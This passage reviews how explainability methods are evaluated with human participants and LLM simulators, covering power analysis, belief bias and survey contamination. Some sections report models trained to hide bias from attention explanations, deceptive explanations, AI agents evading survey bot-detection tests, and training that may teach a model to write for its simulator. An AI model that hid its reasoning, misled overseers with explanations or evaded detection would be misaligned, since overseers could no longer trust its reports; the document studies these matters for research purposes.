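| Confidence and the sentence containing the answer | 75.6% | 74.7% |
| Confidence and the whole passage | 70.4% | 77.6% |

Here the explanations helped workers tell right answers from wrong ones better than confidence alone did. With confidence alone, workers accepted 40% of the wrong answers. With the passage on screen, they accepted 30%. Judging from the accuracy figures, they also accepted more of the right answers, about 85% instead of 76%. Long passages worked less well when spoken, probably because a listener can't skim or go back.

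González and colleagues suggest that the passages helped because they contained new information. Highlights in a film review mark words the reader can already see, but someone who doesn't know who played a film role can check a proposed name against a passage about the film much more easily than they can find the name themselves.

The experiment probably overstates the benefit in ordinary use. González and colleagues removed questions that the system answered correctly but where the passage did not support the answer. They also didn't test confidence on screen, so they compared the on-screen passages with spoken confidence.

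Passages could still mislead people. The system answered that the patron saint of adoptive parents was Anthony of Padua, and gave a passage describing him as a Portuguese priest and friar. The passage contained nothing about adoption, but many workers accepted the answer. Plausible passages that did not answer the question accounted for 60% to 65% of the errors in the explanation conditions.

How well people check depends partly on what they know. In *What can AI do for me?*, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018) studied a quiz in which each question appears word by word and players interrupt as soon as they think they know the answer. Players gain ten points for a right answer and lose five for a wrong interruption. The computer could display its guesses with their scores, highlight important words in the question, and show text from similar material as evidence. Feng and Boyd-Graber switched each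 display on or off at random, giving eight conditions, and analysed 1,983 answers by 30 quiz enthusiasts and 600 by 30 online workers.

Highlights helped the enthusiasts most, and evidence helped the novices most. On one question about Thoreau's essay "Civil Disobedience", three enthusiasts who saw the evidence answered correctly before half the question had appeared. Without the evidence, the earliest correct answer came after 72% had appeared. But with the displays on, novices interrupted the questions about as early as the enthusiasts, though they were less accurate and trusted bad suggestions that the enthusiasts ignored. The condition with every display off also hid the computer's guesses, so comparisons with it measure the computer's help as a whole and not just the explanations.

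A written argument can also be easier to check than an answer alone. In a third experiment, Cohen and colleagues gave 80 students ten LSAT questions each, with a recent language model's answers, six of which were correct.

| What came with the model's answer | Correct decisions | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Probabilities for each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
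| An expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| The language model's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

Students who saw the language model's explanations did better than the model alone, which scored 60%. They accepted more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones, so greater agreement can't account for the improvement. Bansal and colleagues found the opposite on LSAT questions, in the study that supplied the expert explanations. The newer model's explanations were evidently more useful, although the experiment doesn't show why.

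Cohen and colleagues suggest that a written explanation suits a written argument because the reader can compare the two directly. In the visual puzzles, readers first had to translate the sentences into shapes and positions. But each condition had only 20 students, and even with the best explanations they failed to correct more than half of the model's mistakes.

Explanations can provide little of this kind of help on many of the standard tasks used to test them. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues examined 53 collections of English texts used in explanation research. Only 17 had a real application, realistic inputs and questions that people found difficult or slow to answer. A reader can easily judge a 15-word laptop review without an explanation.

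Highlights may be more useful in a long document. In the follow-up study of confidentiality agreements, the researchers warned participants that the model was probably wrong, but participants still said the highlights helped them find the relevant part of the agreement. The model had often found the right evidence but drawn the wrong conclusion from it, so the highlights could still shorten a reader's search.

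## What can a human study prove about an explanation method?

A human study measures what people do after seeing an explanation. Researchers often want to conclude from it that the explanation was accurate, or that one method is better than another. To do so, they have to rule out other possible causes of the result.

### People can succeed with a false explanation

Good performance doesn't show that an explanation is faithful. If the highlights leak the model's answer, people can guess it without learning anything about the model. An explanation can also convince people of something untrue. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) tested this with gender-biased models. People saw each prediction with the model's attention weights and said whether the individual's gender had influenced it. With ordinary weights, they said yes for 66% of the predictions. The researchers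 then trained a model to put little attention on the words that caused the bias. Its predictions were still biased, but people said yes for none of them.

They also gave the manipulated explanations a trust score of 2.67 out of 4, only slightly below the score for the originals, so a study that measured only trust would have mostly missed the manipulation. *Deceptive AI Explanations* (2020) reports slightly more hopeful results. Deceptive explanations may often fool most individuals, but they could be identified by combining the answers of the study's 140 participants.

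A false explanation is less likely to pass a prediction test on new cases, because a wrong account of the model should lead to wrong predictions. In Baer and colleagues' experiment with curves, people made worse predictions when the heatmaps were less accurate. If people predict new cases well when they can no longer see the explanation, that is some evidence that it described the model's behaviour correctly. It is weaker evidence of how the model works inside. In Arora and colleagues' hotel-review experiment, for instance, people learned most about BERT from the word weights of a much simpler model that imitated its answers.

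### Failure has many possible causes

If people predict a model's answers no better with an explanation than without one, the word-importance scores may be wrong. But people may also have misread the colours that show the scores, seen too few examples, forgotten what they learned or rushed. The task may also have been too easy for anyone to need help, or too hard for any explanation of this kind to help.

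Researchers can narrow down the cause of a poor score by including an explanation they know to be correct, for a model that follows a simple rule. If people fail with that explanation too, a poor score for a real method is weak evidence about the method's accuracy. The perfectly placed heatmaps in Baer and colleagues' experiment served this purpose, and many participants still scored close to guessing.

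A method can also fail on one set of data and do well on another. In the Airbnb experiment from *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Shapley values did best and ridge regression weights did worst when the models used extra features such as listing categories. Without those features, people chose the better model 55.1% of the time with ridge regression weights and 52.6% with Shapley values, so someone who ran only one version would have recommended the wrong method for the other.

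These problems matter much less if the goal is to help people. A faithful explanation is no use to people who can't read or remember it. For this goal, an explanation should be judged by whether its users do better with it, and automatic scores are a risky substitute for testing that. For systems that answer questions and select the facts supporting the answer, Schuff found that the standard F1 score was only weakly related to how well people performed. Schuff's own scores were much more closely related to performance, but showing this required human results.

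### When people answer for themselves

Belief bias is people's tendency to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. For example, the argument "All birds are animals, and no animals can fly, so no birds can fly" is valid, but people reject it more often than the same argument about cats. Similarly, participants in a prediction test can give the answer they think is right instead of working out what the model would say. This works well if the model is usually right.

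*On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* tested this with two versions of BERT that answer a question by picking words from a Wikipedia passage. The good model answered about 75% of the test questions correctly. The researchers trained the bad one to pick the first occurrence of the question's last word in the passage, and it got about 15% right. In some passages they also added a sentence that misleads models but not people.

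The 123 online workers picked the words they expected the model to choose, then saw its actual choice. Some saw the ten words with the highest importance scores, and others saw no explanation. The table gives the share of their answers that matched the model's.

| Model and passages | No explanation | Gradient saliency | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good model, ordinary passages | 45% | 79% | 84% |
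| Good model, misleading sentence added | 38% | 49% | 52% |
| Bad model, ordinary passages | 16% | 69% | 58% |
| Bad model, misleading sentence added | 12% | 72% | 63% |

Integrated Gradients did better with the good model, and gradient saliency did better with the bad one. Changing the passages didn't change which method did better, but for the good model it lowered both methods' success by at least 30 points. A researcher who tested only the good model on ordinary passages would have recommended Integrated Gradients and overestimated how much it helps.

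Without explanations, people working with the bad model gave the correct answer 48% of the time and the model's answer 16% of the time. They saw the model's actual answer after every question but still didn't discover its simple rule.

The size of the gains is doubtful, because the highlights could simply mark the words the model had chosen, which is a form of leakage. Each condition also had only about ten people. The statistical test compared average scores for each question, so it didn't account for some people being better at the task. The reversal is a good reason to test several models, but someone should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on it to choose between these two methods.

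In a second experiment, 48 people saw explanations of two models side by side and chose the better model. When one was good and the other bad, they were right 95% of the time with Integrated Gradients and 89% with gradient saliency, a difference that could be due to chance. When the second model was mediocre instead of bad, the figures were 52% and 85%. In half of the comments about Integrated Gradients in that comparison, people complained that it highlighted irrelevant words. The model may have used those words, so the result doesn't show that Integrated Gradients was less faithful.

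Besides testing models of different quality, researchers can reduce belief bias by using invented subjects, such as which medicine to recommend to an alien. Time pressure makes people rely more on what they already believe, and online workers usually earn more per hour by finishing quickly, so researchers can also remove the incentive to hurry.

### Predictions and opinions may not forecast decisions

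Prediction tests are popular partly because they are cheaper than decision studies. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) checked whether the two give the same results. People looked at 24 photographs of meals, and a simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time. It explained its answers with either four photographs of similar meals or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised.

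In one experiment, 183 people knew the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. In another, 102 people made the decision themselves, and 65 of them saw the AI's answer and both kinds of explanation.

| | Predicting the AI's answer | Making the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation most people preferred | Similar meals (62%) | Ingredients (63%) |
| Trust out of 5, similar meals | 3.55 | 3.44 |
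| Trust out of 5, ingredients | 3.40 | 3.68 |
| Correct when the AI had made a mistake, similar meals | 40% | 63% |
| Correct when the AI had made a mistake, ingredients | 41% | 48% |

People predicted the AI's answers equally well with both explanations (64%), so the prediction test did not reveal that showing people similar meals would help them catch many more of the AI's mistakes. The opinions of the people making decisions were misleading, since they preferred and trusted the explanation that left them with more errors.

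Buçinca and colleagues suggest that a prediction test forces people to study the explanation, while someone making a decision can ignore it and accept the answer. Eleven people who thought aloud while making the decisions mostly preferred the similar meals, as the prediction group had. Talking through each case may have made them pay more attention than usual.

The explanations did help people make more correct decisions. People got 46% right without the AI, 68% with its answer and 74% when it also gave an explanation, but this was still no better than the AI alone.

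The study compared one pair of explanations for photographs, and its two experiments recruited and paid people separately. Both experiments gave the same main results when repeated. The study shows that a prediction test can miss a difference that matters for decisions, but not how often that happens. Because the AI was simulated, the study also could not test faithfulness.

### Testing people on a model with a known fault

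With most models, nobody knows what participants ought to conclude from an explanation. Researchers can solve this by planting a fault in the model, because a good explanation should then make people trust the model less. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) describes the basic form of such a study, in which participants in the control condition see the faulty model's predictions without explanations.

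Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. The testers saw photographs, the classifier's answers and one of three kinds of gradient-based heatmap, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to recommend selling the classifier. One classifier was sound, and the others had faults such as wrong labels in the training data or reliance on the photograph's background.

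People firmly rejected the classifier trained on wrong labels, with median ratings of 1 or 2, but most gave its wrong answers as their reason, not the heatmaps. If the study hadn't asked for reasons, readers could easily have concluded that the heatmaps exposed the bad classifier. Most people knew enough about dogs to notice a wrong answer, and Adebayo and colleagues caution that people might rely more on heatmaps in an unfamiliar task.

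The classifier that relied on backgrounds got median ratings of 2 or 3, and some people would still have sold it. Most of them had noticed that the heatmap didn't highlight what they expected, but they seem to have been unsure what to do about it.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added a control group in a larger study, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted signals such as a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in one class of training images. To confirm that a model relied on the planted signal, they counted it as defective only if adding the signal to other images made it switch to that class more than 85% of the time.

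The 200 participants rated dog-breed classifiers from 1 to 5. The researchers warned some participants that a model might rely on such a signal. SmoothGrad is a heatmap that averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. TCAV measures how strongly a concept chosen in advance, such as stripes, affects the model's answer. The table shows median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Defective model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Defective model, warning |
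|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude, by a strict standard, that only people who had both the warning and TCAV rejected the defective model. Without a warning, people who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the defective model a point lower than the sound one, while the control group rated the two models the same. The explanations may have raised some doubt, though a rating of 3 would probably not stop anyone from using the model.

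A human study needs a sound model as much as a defective one. People who saw influential training examples gave both models a 3, so those explanations made them more cautious without helping them tell the models apart. In separate automatic tests, the heatmaps often highlighted the planted signal even when the model didn't rely on it. In a study with only defective models, such false alarms would have looked like successes.

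*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) uses an automated measure to argue that some explanations may reveal unknown signals after all. Both results could be true, because an explanation can contain a clue that people don't recognise.

### How many people does a study need?

A study can also miss a useful explanation because it is too small. Suppose people predict a model's answers correctly 70% of the time without an explanation and 75% with one. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, known as 80% power, and accept a 5% risk of a false positive. If the two groups contain different people, the number of independent responses needed in each is about:

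n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracy rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% risk, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. The result is 7.84 × 0.3975 ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,250 responses per group.

Several responses from one person are not independent, because someone who is good at the task will tend to get more of them right. If each person gives m responses, and any two of them have a correlation of r, the total has to be multiplied by:

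1 + (m − 1) × r

If each person gives 30 responses and the correlation between responses from the same person is only 0.05, each group needs 2.45 times as many responses as it would if they were independent. That is about 3,060 responses, or 102 people. Asking each person for 100 responses doesn't help much, since a group still needs 75 people. If the correlation is 0.20, a group giving 30 responses each needs about 283 people, so it is worth running a pilot study to estimate the correlation.

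Many published studies are much smaller. The last column below shows the smallest rise from 70% that a study of each size would have an 80% chance of detecting, calculated with the same formulas and a correlation of 0.05.

| Study | People per group | Responses per person | Smallest rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| González and colleagues (spoken and on-screen answers) | 75 | 40 | 6 points |
| Lai and Tan (fake hotel reviews) | 80 | 20 | 6 points |
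| Zafar and colleagues (highlighted sentences) | 12 to 15 | 50 | 11 to 13 points |
| Cohen and colleagues (LSAT questions) | 20 | 10 | 14 points |
| *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (predicting answers) | About 10 | 20 after training | 16 points |

None of these studies could reliably detect a rise of 5 points, although the experiments by Bansal and colleagues came close to having enough people, with about 100 per condition. A study using a group of 20 people who answer ten questions each would detect such a rise only about 15% of the time. The difference it measured would have to exceed 10 points to be statistically significant, so a small study that finds an effect will usually exaggerate it.

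Comparing each person with their own earlier performance can reduce the number of people a study needs, because it removes some of the variation between people. Hase and Bansal did this, but with only 32 students, their results for text were still too imprecise to rule out a useful gain.

The number of texts matters too. In the statistical model for the Airbnb experiment, differences in difficulty between the listings were larger than almost every other effect, including most effects of the explanation method. If a thousand people judged the same ten texts, the result would be precise for those texts but might not hold for others.

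### Who should take part?

The participants should resemble the people who will use the explanations. Online workers are a reasonable choice if the explanations are for the general public. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, cite earlier evidence that non-experts' combined judgements can be as good as experts' on a range of language tasks. But labelling a text is different from interpreting an explanation of a neural network. An engineer might have made better use of the apparently irrelevant words that Integrated Gradients highlighted in the belief-bias study. In Feng and Boyd-Graber's quiz experiment, enthusiasts benefited most from highlights and novices from supporting evidence, so a result from one group may not apply to another.

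Experts are harder to recruit in large numbers. With 12 experts in each group and 30 responses from each, a study could reliably detect only a rise of about 14 points or more. A small expert study can still show how professionals use an explanation and where they misunderstand it, but it can't rule out a modest benefit.

Online workers may also pay little attention. *Deceptive AI Explanations* excluded 60 of its 200 participants because they spent less than five seconds per question or gave the same answer to all 25. Buçinca and colleagues excluded 28 of 313 people who failed common-sense questions such as what colour the sky is. Careless answers move every group's results closer to chance, which makes a useful explanation look less useful.

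### Participants who use language models

An answer may now come from a language model instead of a person. This is mainly a concern for recent and future studies, since most of the prediction experiments on highlighted words predate ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) looked for AI agents that complete whole surveys. They chose five tests that real people almost never failed, such as instructions in transparent text that only a machine would read. Among 211 people who took the survey in person, 2.4% failed at least one test. The rate was 6% on the recruitment platform Prolific, between 8% and 20% on five other platforms, and 41% on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Many older explanation studies recruited their participants from Mechanical Turk, which stopped accepting new customers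 at the end of July 2026.

Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study with lower figures, which flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and around 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Prolific paid for that study and has not let outside researchers examine its detection tool. Zhang and colleagues' figures may overestimate the share of AI agents, because people who paste text or look up answers can also fail the tests. Still, both studies found by far the most suspicious responses on Mechanical Turk.

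*Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) points out that people who do the study themselves but ask a chatbot for help are a separate problem. One of its authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but the distinction is sound, and tests designed to catch agents may miss such people. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) estimated that about 30% of workers used a language model on a text summarisation task. Asking workers not to use one and making it harder to do so, for example by blocking copy and paste, cut the rate by about half.

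*Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question. That doesn't prove they used a chatbot, but many of the answers looked machine-written, including one that mentioned not experiencing confusion "in the same way humans do".

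Researchers have noticed the problem, but some don't know how to prevent it. Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers online, and 44 had seen answers that appeared to come from language models. Ten of the 44 had expected this but taken no precautions, and five of these ten said they were unsure what to do.

Prediction tests usually ask for a choice rather than a written answer, so the risk that participants use AI to respond is probably lower. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* puts text-rich tasks at the highest risk and supervised studies among the lowest. But a participant can still paste a review into a chatbot and ask which answer a classifier would give.

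Suppose a fifth of the responses in both groups come from a language model that is right 80% of the time with or without the explanation. If the explanation raises real people's accuracy from 70% to 75%, the measured accuracy will rise from 72% to 76%. The measured effect shrinks from 5 points to 4, so each group needs about 1,880 independent responses instead of 1,250 to detect it. The error could also go the other way if people turn to a chatbot more often in one group than in the other, for example because the text is harder to judge without highlights.

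Supervising participants in person is the safest solution, but also the most expensive. Online, researchers can ask people not to use a chatbot, block pasting and include several hidden tests. They should also vary the tests, because an agent that Zhang and colleagues built with full knowledge of their tests escaped detection every time. It cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1, so few people would have a financial reason to use it now.

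### Matching the study to the claim

The right design depends on what the researchers want to claim about the explanations.

| Claim | Study that would support it |
|---|---|
| They are true of the model | Plant a known cause in the training data, confirm that the model relies on it, and check whether the method finds it. Repeat with several models and causes, and include a sound model to count false alarms. This needs no participants. |
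| People understand them | Ask questions that the display can answer, such as which of two words has the higher score, and others where the right response is "cannot tell from this explanation". |
| They help people predict the model's answers | Let people study explained examples, then remove the explanations and have them predict answers to new and edited texts. Compare them with a no-explanation control, and include many texts on which the model is wrong. |
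| They help people make decisions | Have the intended users do the real task. Compare the explanation with the model's answer and confidence alone, and count separately how often people accept right and wrong answers. |

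## Can language models take the place of human participants?

A prediction test may need a hundred people in each group, so researchers often give it to a language model instead. This simulated participant, which many papers call a judge or simulator, usually takes a counterfactual simulation test. It receives a question, another model's answer and an explanation, then predicts the other model's answer to a changed version of the question.

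### Do they answer as people do?

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) defines two measures for such tests and compares human and simulated participants. In one example, GPT-4 answered that BLT sandwiches are hard to get in Casablanca because people in Morocco, a Muslim-majority country, don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it said the opposite.

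To test an explanation, Chen and colleagues had language models write six or ten changed questions, then set aside those whose answer the explanation didn't imply. They scored the remaining questions as follows:

precision = remaining questions to which the model gave the implied answer ÷ all remaining questions

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of remaining questions

If six questions remain and the model answers five of them as its explanation implies, precision is 83%. An explanation about meat implies answers to more varied questions than one about pork, so it has higher generality. Precision and generality were practically unrelated, so an explanation that covers many cases can still be wrong about them.

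On StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that each require several facts, precision was between 77% and 84%, where chance is 50%. Chen and colleagues had no condition without explanations, so these figures don't show how much the explanations helped. But when they made the model justify an answer it had not chosen, precision fell from 83% to 38%, so the measure can detect bad explanations.

The predictions on StrategyQA came from online workers who had passed an 11-question exam, and even they disagreed about what an explanation implied. One explanation compared the average lifespans of monkeys and humans. Some workers thought it implied an answer to whether turtles can outlive sharks, because the model would compare lifespans again. Others thought it didn't, because it gave no lifespan for turtles or sharks. To reduce such disagreements, the researchers told workers to treat the task as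 a logic problem and use common knowledge only to fill gaps.

With those instructions, two people agreed with each other with a Cohen's kappa of 0.50. GPT-4 agreed with people almost as well, at 0.49, and the older GPT-3.5 agreed with them less, at 0.34. On a second task, choosing which of two replies a model would prefer, people agreed with each other at only 0.27 and GPT-4 agreed with them at 0.30. Chen and colleagues therefore used GPT-4 instead of people for that task.

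The first comparison is good evidence that GPT-4 can work out what an explanation implies. The second is weaker evidence, because matching people who hardly agree with each other shows little. Neither shows that GPT-4 reads explanations as an ordinary user does, since ordinary users don't have to pass an exam and aren't told to reason logically.

### Large gains for judges, small gains for people

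*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (January 2026) compares people and judges on StrategyQA questions with and without explanations. The models explained their answers either by reasoning step by step before answering or by justifying the answer afterwards. The researchers changed each question in seven ways. Three language models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3, each wrote one follow-up question. The other four changes followed fixed recipes:

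- A flipped assumption adds a condition meant to reverse the answer. One question asked whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace bowling pins, and the changed version supposed that someone had altered them to the right size, shape and weight.
- A substituted word replaces the main term with a related one, such as "car" with "sports car".
- A changed quantity replaces a word like "all" with "some".
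- Added context states a relevant fact, for example that the animal in a question about pets is a large wild tiger.

Explanations raised the accuracy of the weaker judge, GPT-3.5, by an average of 0.302 (about 30 percentage points) for step-by-step reasoning and 0.315 for later justifications. For the stronger judge, GPT-4.1, the gains were 0.149 and 0.156.

The human study used 50 of the original questions, each with all seven changes, and explanations from GPT-4. The 28 volunteers were students, most of whom used language models often. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% without explanations to 63.4% with them. The judges' gains in the table are averaged over GPT-4's two kinds of explanation and cover the full set of questions instead of the 50 that people saw.

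| Changed question | People, no explanation | People, explanation | Weaker judge's gain | Stronger judge's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% | 30 points | 20 points |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% | 32 | 17 |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% | 34 | 19 |
| Flipped assumption | 36% | 40% | 30 | 22 |
| Added context | 76% | 82% | 22 | 1 |
| Substituted word | 76% | 80% | 35 | 20 |
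| Changed quantity | 82% | 84% | 28 | 22 |

The paper concludes that explanations improved predictions for people as well as judges, which is too strong a claim for people. With 100 questions of each kind, a 2-point gain could easily be due to chance. Everyone also first made predictions without explanations, so some of the gain may have come from practice.

Much of the difference between people and judges comes from the scoring. People had to answer yes or no every time, while judges could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer. The next table averages the results for GPT-4's step-by-step explanations over the seven kinds of question.

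| | Weaker judge, no explanation | Weaker judge, explanation | Stronger judge, no explanation | Stronger judge, explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made a prediction | 52% | 85% | 64% | 81% |
| Right when it made one | 84% | 86% | 84% | 86% |
| Right overall | 44% | 74% | 54% | 70% |

Explanations mainly led the judges to make more predictions, and hardly made those predictions more reliable. Nobody knows how many of the extra questions the judges would have got right without explanations if they had been forced to answer. If they had tossed a coin whenever they declined, the weaker judge's gain would shrink from 30 points to about 13, and the stronger judge's from 16 to about 7. Both would still be well above the 2-point gain for people.

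The weaker judge gave the same yes/no answer as people 60.1% of the time without explanations and 59.1% with them. The stronger judge did no better, averaging about 57% in both cases. These rates are very low for a substitute. If people are right 61% of the time, a judge is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, they will agree on about 57% of the questions. A more capable judge may therefore predict the explained model better without imitating people any better.

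The volunteers' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5 when they saw explanations, but their accuracy barely changed. Their comments suggest how explanations can mislead. One GPT-4 explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer took this to mean that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. The paper cites this as a case where a plausible detail turned a correct prediction into a wrong one. A study that used only the judges would have reported large gains and missed the unwarranted confidence.

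### Words, sentences and step-by-step reasoning

Later in 2026, Hong and Roth, who also ran the January experiment, compared different kinds of explanation using only simulated participants. The explanations were for three small open models that answered questions about Wikipedia passages. Each of the 1,204 test cases paired two questions about the same passage. The judge, GPT-5-mini, received a model's answer to the first question and predicted its answer to the second.

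A Shapley-based method chose the most important words and sentences, and a fixed template turned them into an explanation. For a question about who patented a steam engine in 1805, the word explanation shown to the judge gave "Arthur" as the most important token. The sentence explanation quoted the whole sentence about Arthur Woolf and his engines.

The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to the share of predictions that exactly matched the model's answer. The last column shows the Llama 3 test repeated with DeepSeek-R1 as the judge.

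| Explanation | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen 2.5 | Llama 3, second judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 | −0.1 |
| Top sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 | +3.9 |
| Top sentence and word | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 | +3.9 |
| Top evidence, rewritten more fluently | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 | +0.6 |
| The model's later justification | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 | +1.6 |
| The model's step-by-step reasoning | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 | +17.9 |

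Hong and Roth conclude that single words give too little context to be useful. But the prompts they print do not include the Wikipedia passage, so a quoted sentence also gave the judge text it had not seen. For instance, the sentence about Woolf mentions an invention he made in 1804, which could help with another question about the passage, while the word "Arthur" could hardly help with anything.

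A control with random sentences shows that this matters. For Llama 3, a random sentence from the passage added 4.5 points, about a quarter of the gain from the top sentence. The rest of the gain may not come from the judge learning what the model relied on. Many of the unanswerable questions in this collection imitate answerable ones, so the sentence that matters for one question may also contain what the judge needs for the next.

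The step-by-step reasoning has the same problem. Qwen's own reasoning improved predictions of its answers by 22.3 points, but Mistral's reasoning improved them by 21.8. So most of the judge's gain came from information about the passage or the task, and only a little from information about Qwen itself. In a separate test, Hong and Roth trained a small model to imitate the answers of each model being explained, with or without that model's explanations. Sentence explanations made almost no difference, but step-by-step reasoning improved the imitation of Llama 3 by 15.3 points.

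The judges' predictions also changed with wording in ways that are hard to explain. Adding the top word to the top sentence nearly halved the gain for Llama 3, although the judge still had the whole sentence. The gain from the sentence alone was 16.9 points with one judge and 3.9 with the other. The two judges made exactly the same prediction on only 29% of the questions with sentence explanations.

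This is weak evidence against highlighted words, because a person looking at highlights can usually read the rest of the text, and a word that mattered for one question about a passage may not matter for another. It does agree with human studies on new texts, where LIME's lists of words did not clearly help Hase and Bansal's students. A test of word explanations should show the whole text in every condition. Otherwise, longer explanations have an advantage just because they contain more of the text.

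### Simulators of different strengths

A single word can be very informative if the explanation also describes what happens when that word changes. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) investigated odd behaviour by language models on real users' prompts. In 26 of 30 responses, one model gave the range of a short random-number function as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. When an automated investigator renamed the function's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. A reader told that the names had misled the model could predict this change, while a reader shown only a highlight on "max" would have to guess it.

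Karvonen and colleagues collected thousands of such explanations, each based on experiments with edited prompts, and trained two models to produce similar explanations of their own behaviour. They tested the models' explanations on five simulators of different abilities. Each simulator read a conversation, with or without the model's explanation, and predicted whether a particular edit would change the model's behaviour.

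Explanations from the untrained models didn't help. Explanations from the trained models helped the weakest simulators but made the strongest ones less accurate. The trained models made confident, specific statements about what would change their behaviour, and these were often wrong. Strong simulators already predicted well from the conversation alone, so relying on these statements could improve their predictions less and harm them more.

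A researcher would have concluded that the training worked if they had used only a weak simulator, and that it did harm if they had used only a strong one. Neither result shows what would happen with people. They might do worse than a strong simulator on the conversation alone and benefit from a rough hint, or they might trust a confident falsehood even more than a simulator would.

Results are more convincing when several simulators agree. Karvonen and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 4.8 three tools for reading a model's internal activity, and none of them improved its predictions. The same was true of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These results still only show how well language models use the tools, and a specialist might use them differently.

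The choice of simulator matters even more when researchers train models to do well on the test. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded a model for reasoning that helped a simulator predict its answers. When they planted a cue in the prompt, such as a professor's opinion, the training improved a monitor's score for detecting the cue's influence by 35 points, but it improved the simulator's accuracy on more general changes to the questions by only 2 points. Such training can teach a model to write for the simulator, so researchers should test the model's reasoning on people before describing it as easier for people to understand.

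### Modelling how people reason

Another approach is to build a simulated participant that makes human mistakes. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) first asked 20 undergraduates to think aloud while predicting a model's decisions from tables with five features, such as a wine's acidity and alcohol content. Some students saw only the size of each feature's importance, and others also saw which answer the feature supported.

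Students who saw the direction roughly added up the evidence for each answer. Those who saw only sizes used several strategies. Some mistakenly treated the importance scores as properties of the wine, reasoning, for example, that it was type 1 if one feature had a higher score than another. Some gave up on the explanations and watched a few features that seemed to matter.

Bin Rawshan and colleagues turned these strategies into programs with limited memory and attention. In most of them, a simulated person compares the new case with remembered examples. Each example has a weight:

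weight = e^(−α × distance) ÷ √(time since the person saw it)

Here distance measures how much the two cases differ on the features the person attends to, and α sets how quickly the weight falls as distance grows. If two examples are equally similar to the new case, one seen four steps ago counts half as much as one seen a single step ago. The program discards examples that are too old. The probability of an answer is the total weight of the remaining examples with that answer, divided by the total weight of all remaining examples.

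The researchers fitted the programs to the answers of 335 online participants. Of those who had learned with directional scores, only 32% to 65%, depending on the dataset, seemed to keep adding up evidence once the scores disappeared. The rest seemed to go back to watching a few features. Random guessing best fitted the answers of about 14% of participants. These results give clues about why people fail that an ordinary judge's accuracy score can't provide.

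Average accuracy in CoAX's simulated groups correlated at 0.99 with that of real people. But the researchers had set the simulated people's strategies and memory limits using those same participants, so this doesn't show that CoAX can predict how people will react to a new kind of explanation. CoAX gave participants' individual answers a higher probability than simpler machine-learning models did. But on a measure that penalizes extra parameters, a small neural network did better when participants saw directional scores (21.3 against 25.7, where lower is better).

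CoAX would also need considerable changes to work on text, where cases don't share a fixed set of features. Bin Rawshan and colleagues present CoAX as a way to form hypotheses, which researchers would still have to test on real people.

### What a simulated participant can settle

The strongest argument for simulated participants is that they cost less than people. Karvonen and colleagues tested their tools on 1,294 claims about one model alone, and repeated the evaluation with different settings and simulators. Few research groups could afford to do that with people. A language model can also start each question with no memory of the previous one, so it can be tested with and without an explanation, in either order, without improving through practice.

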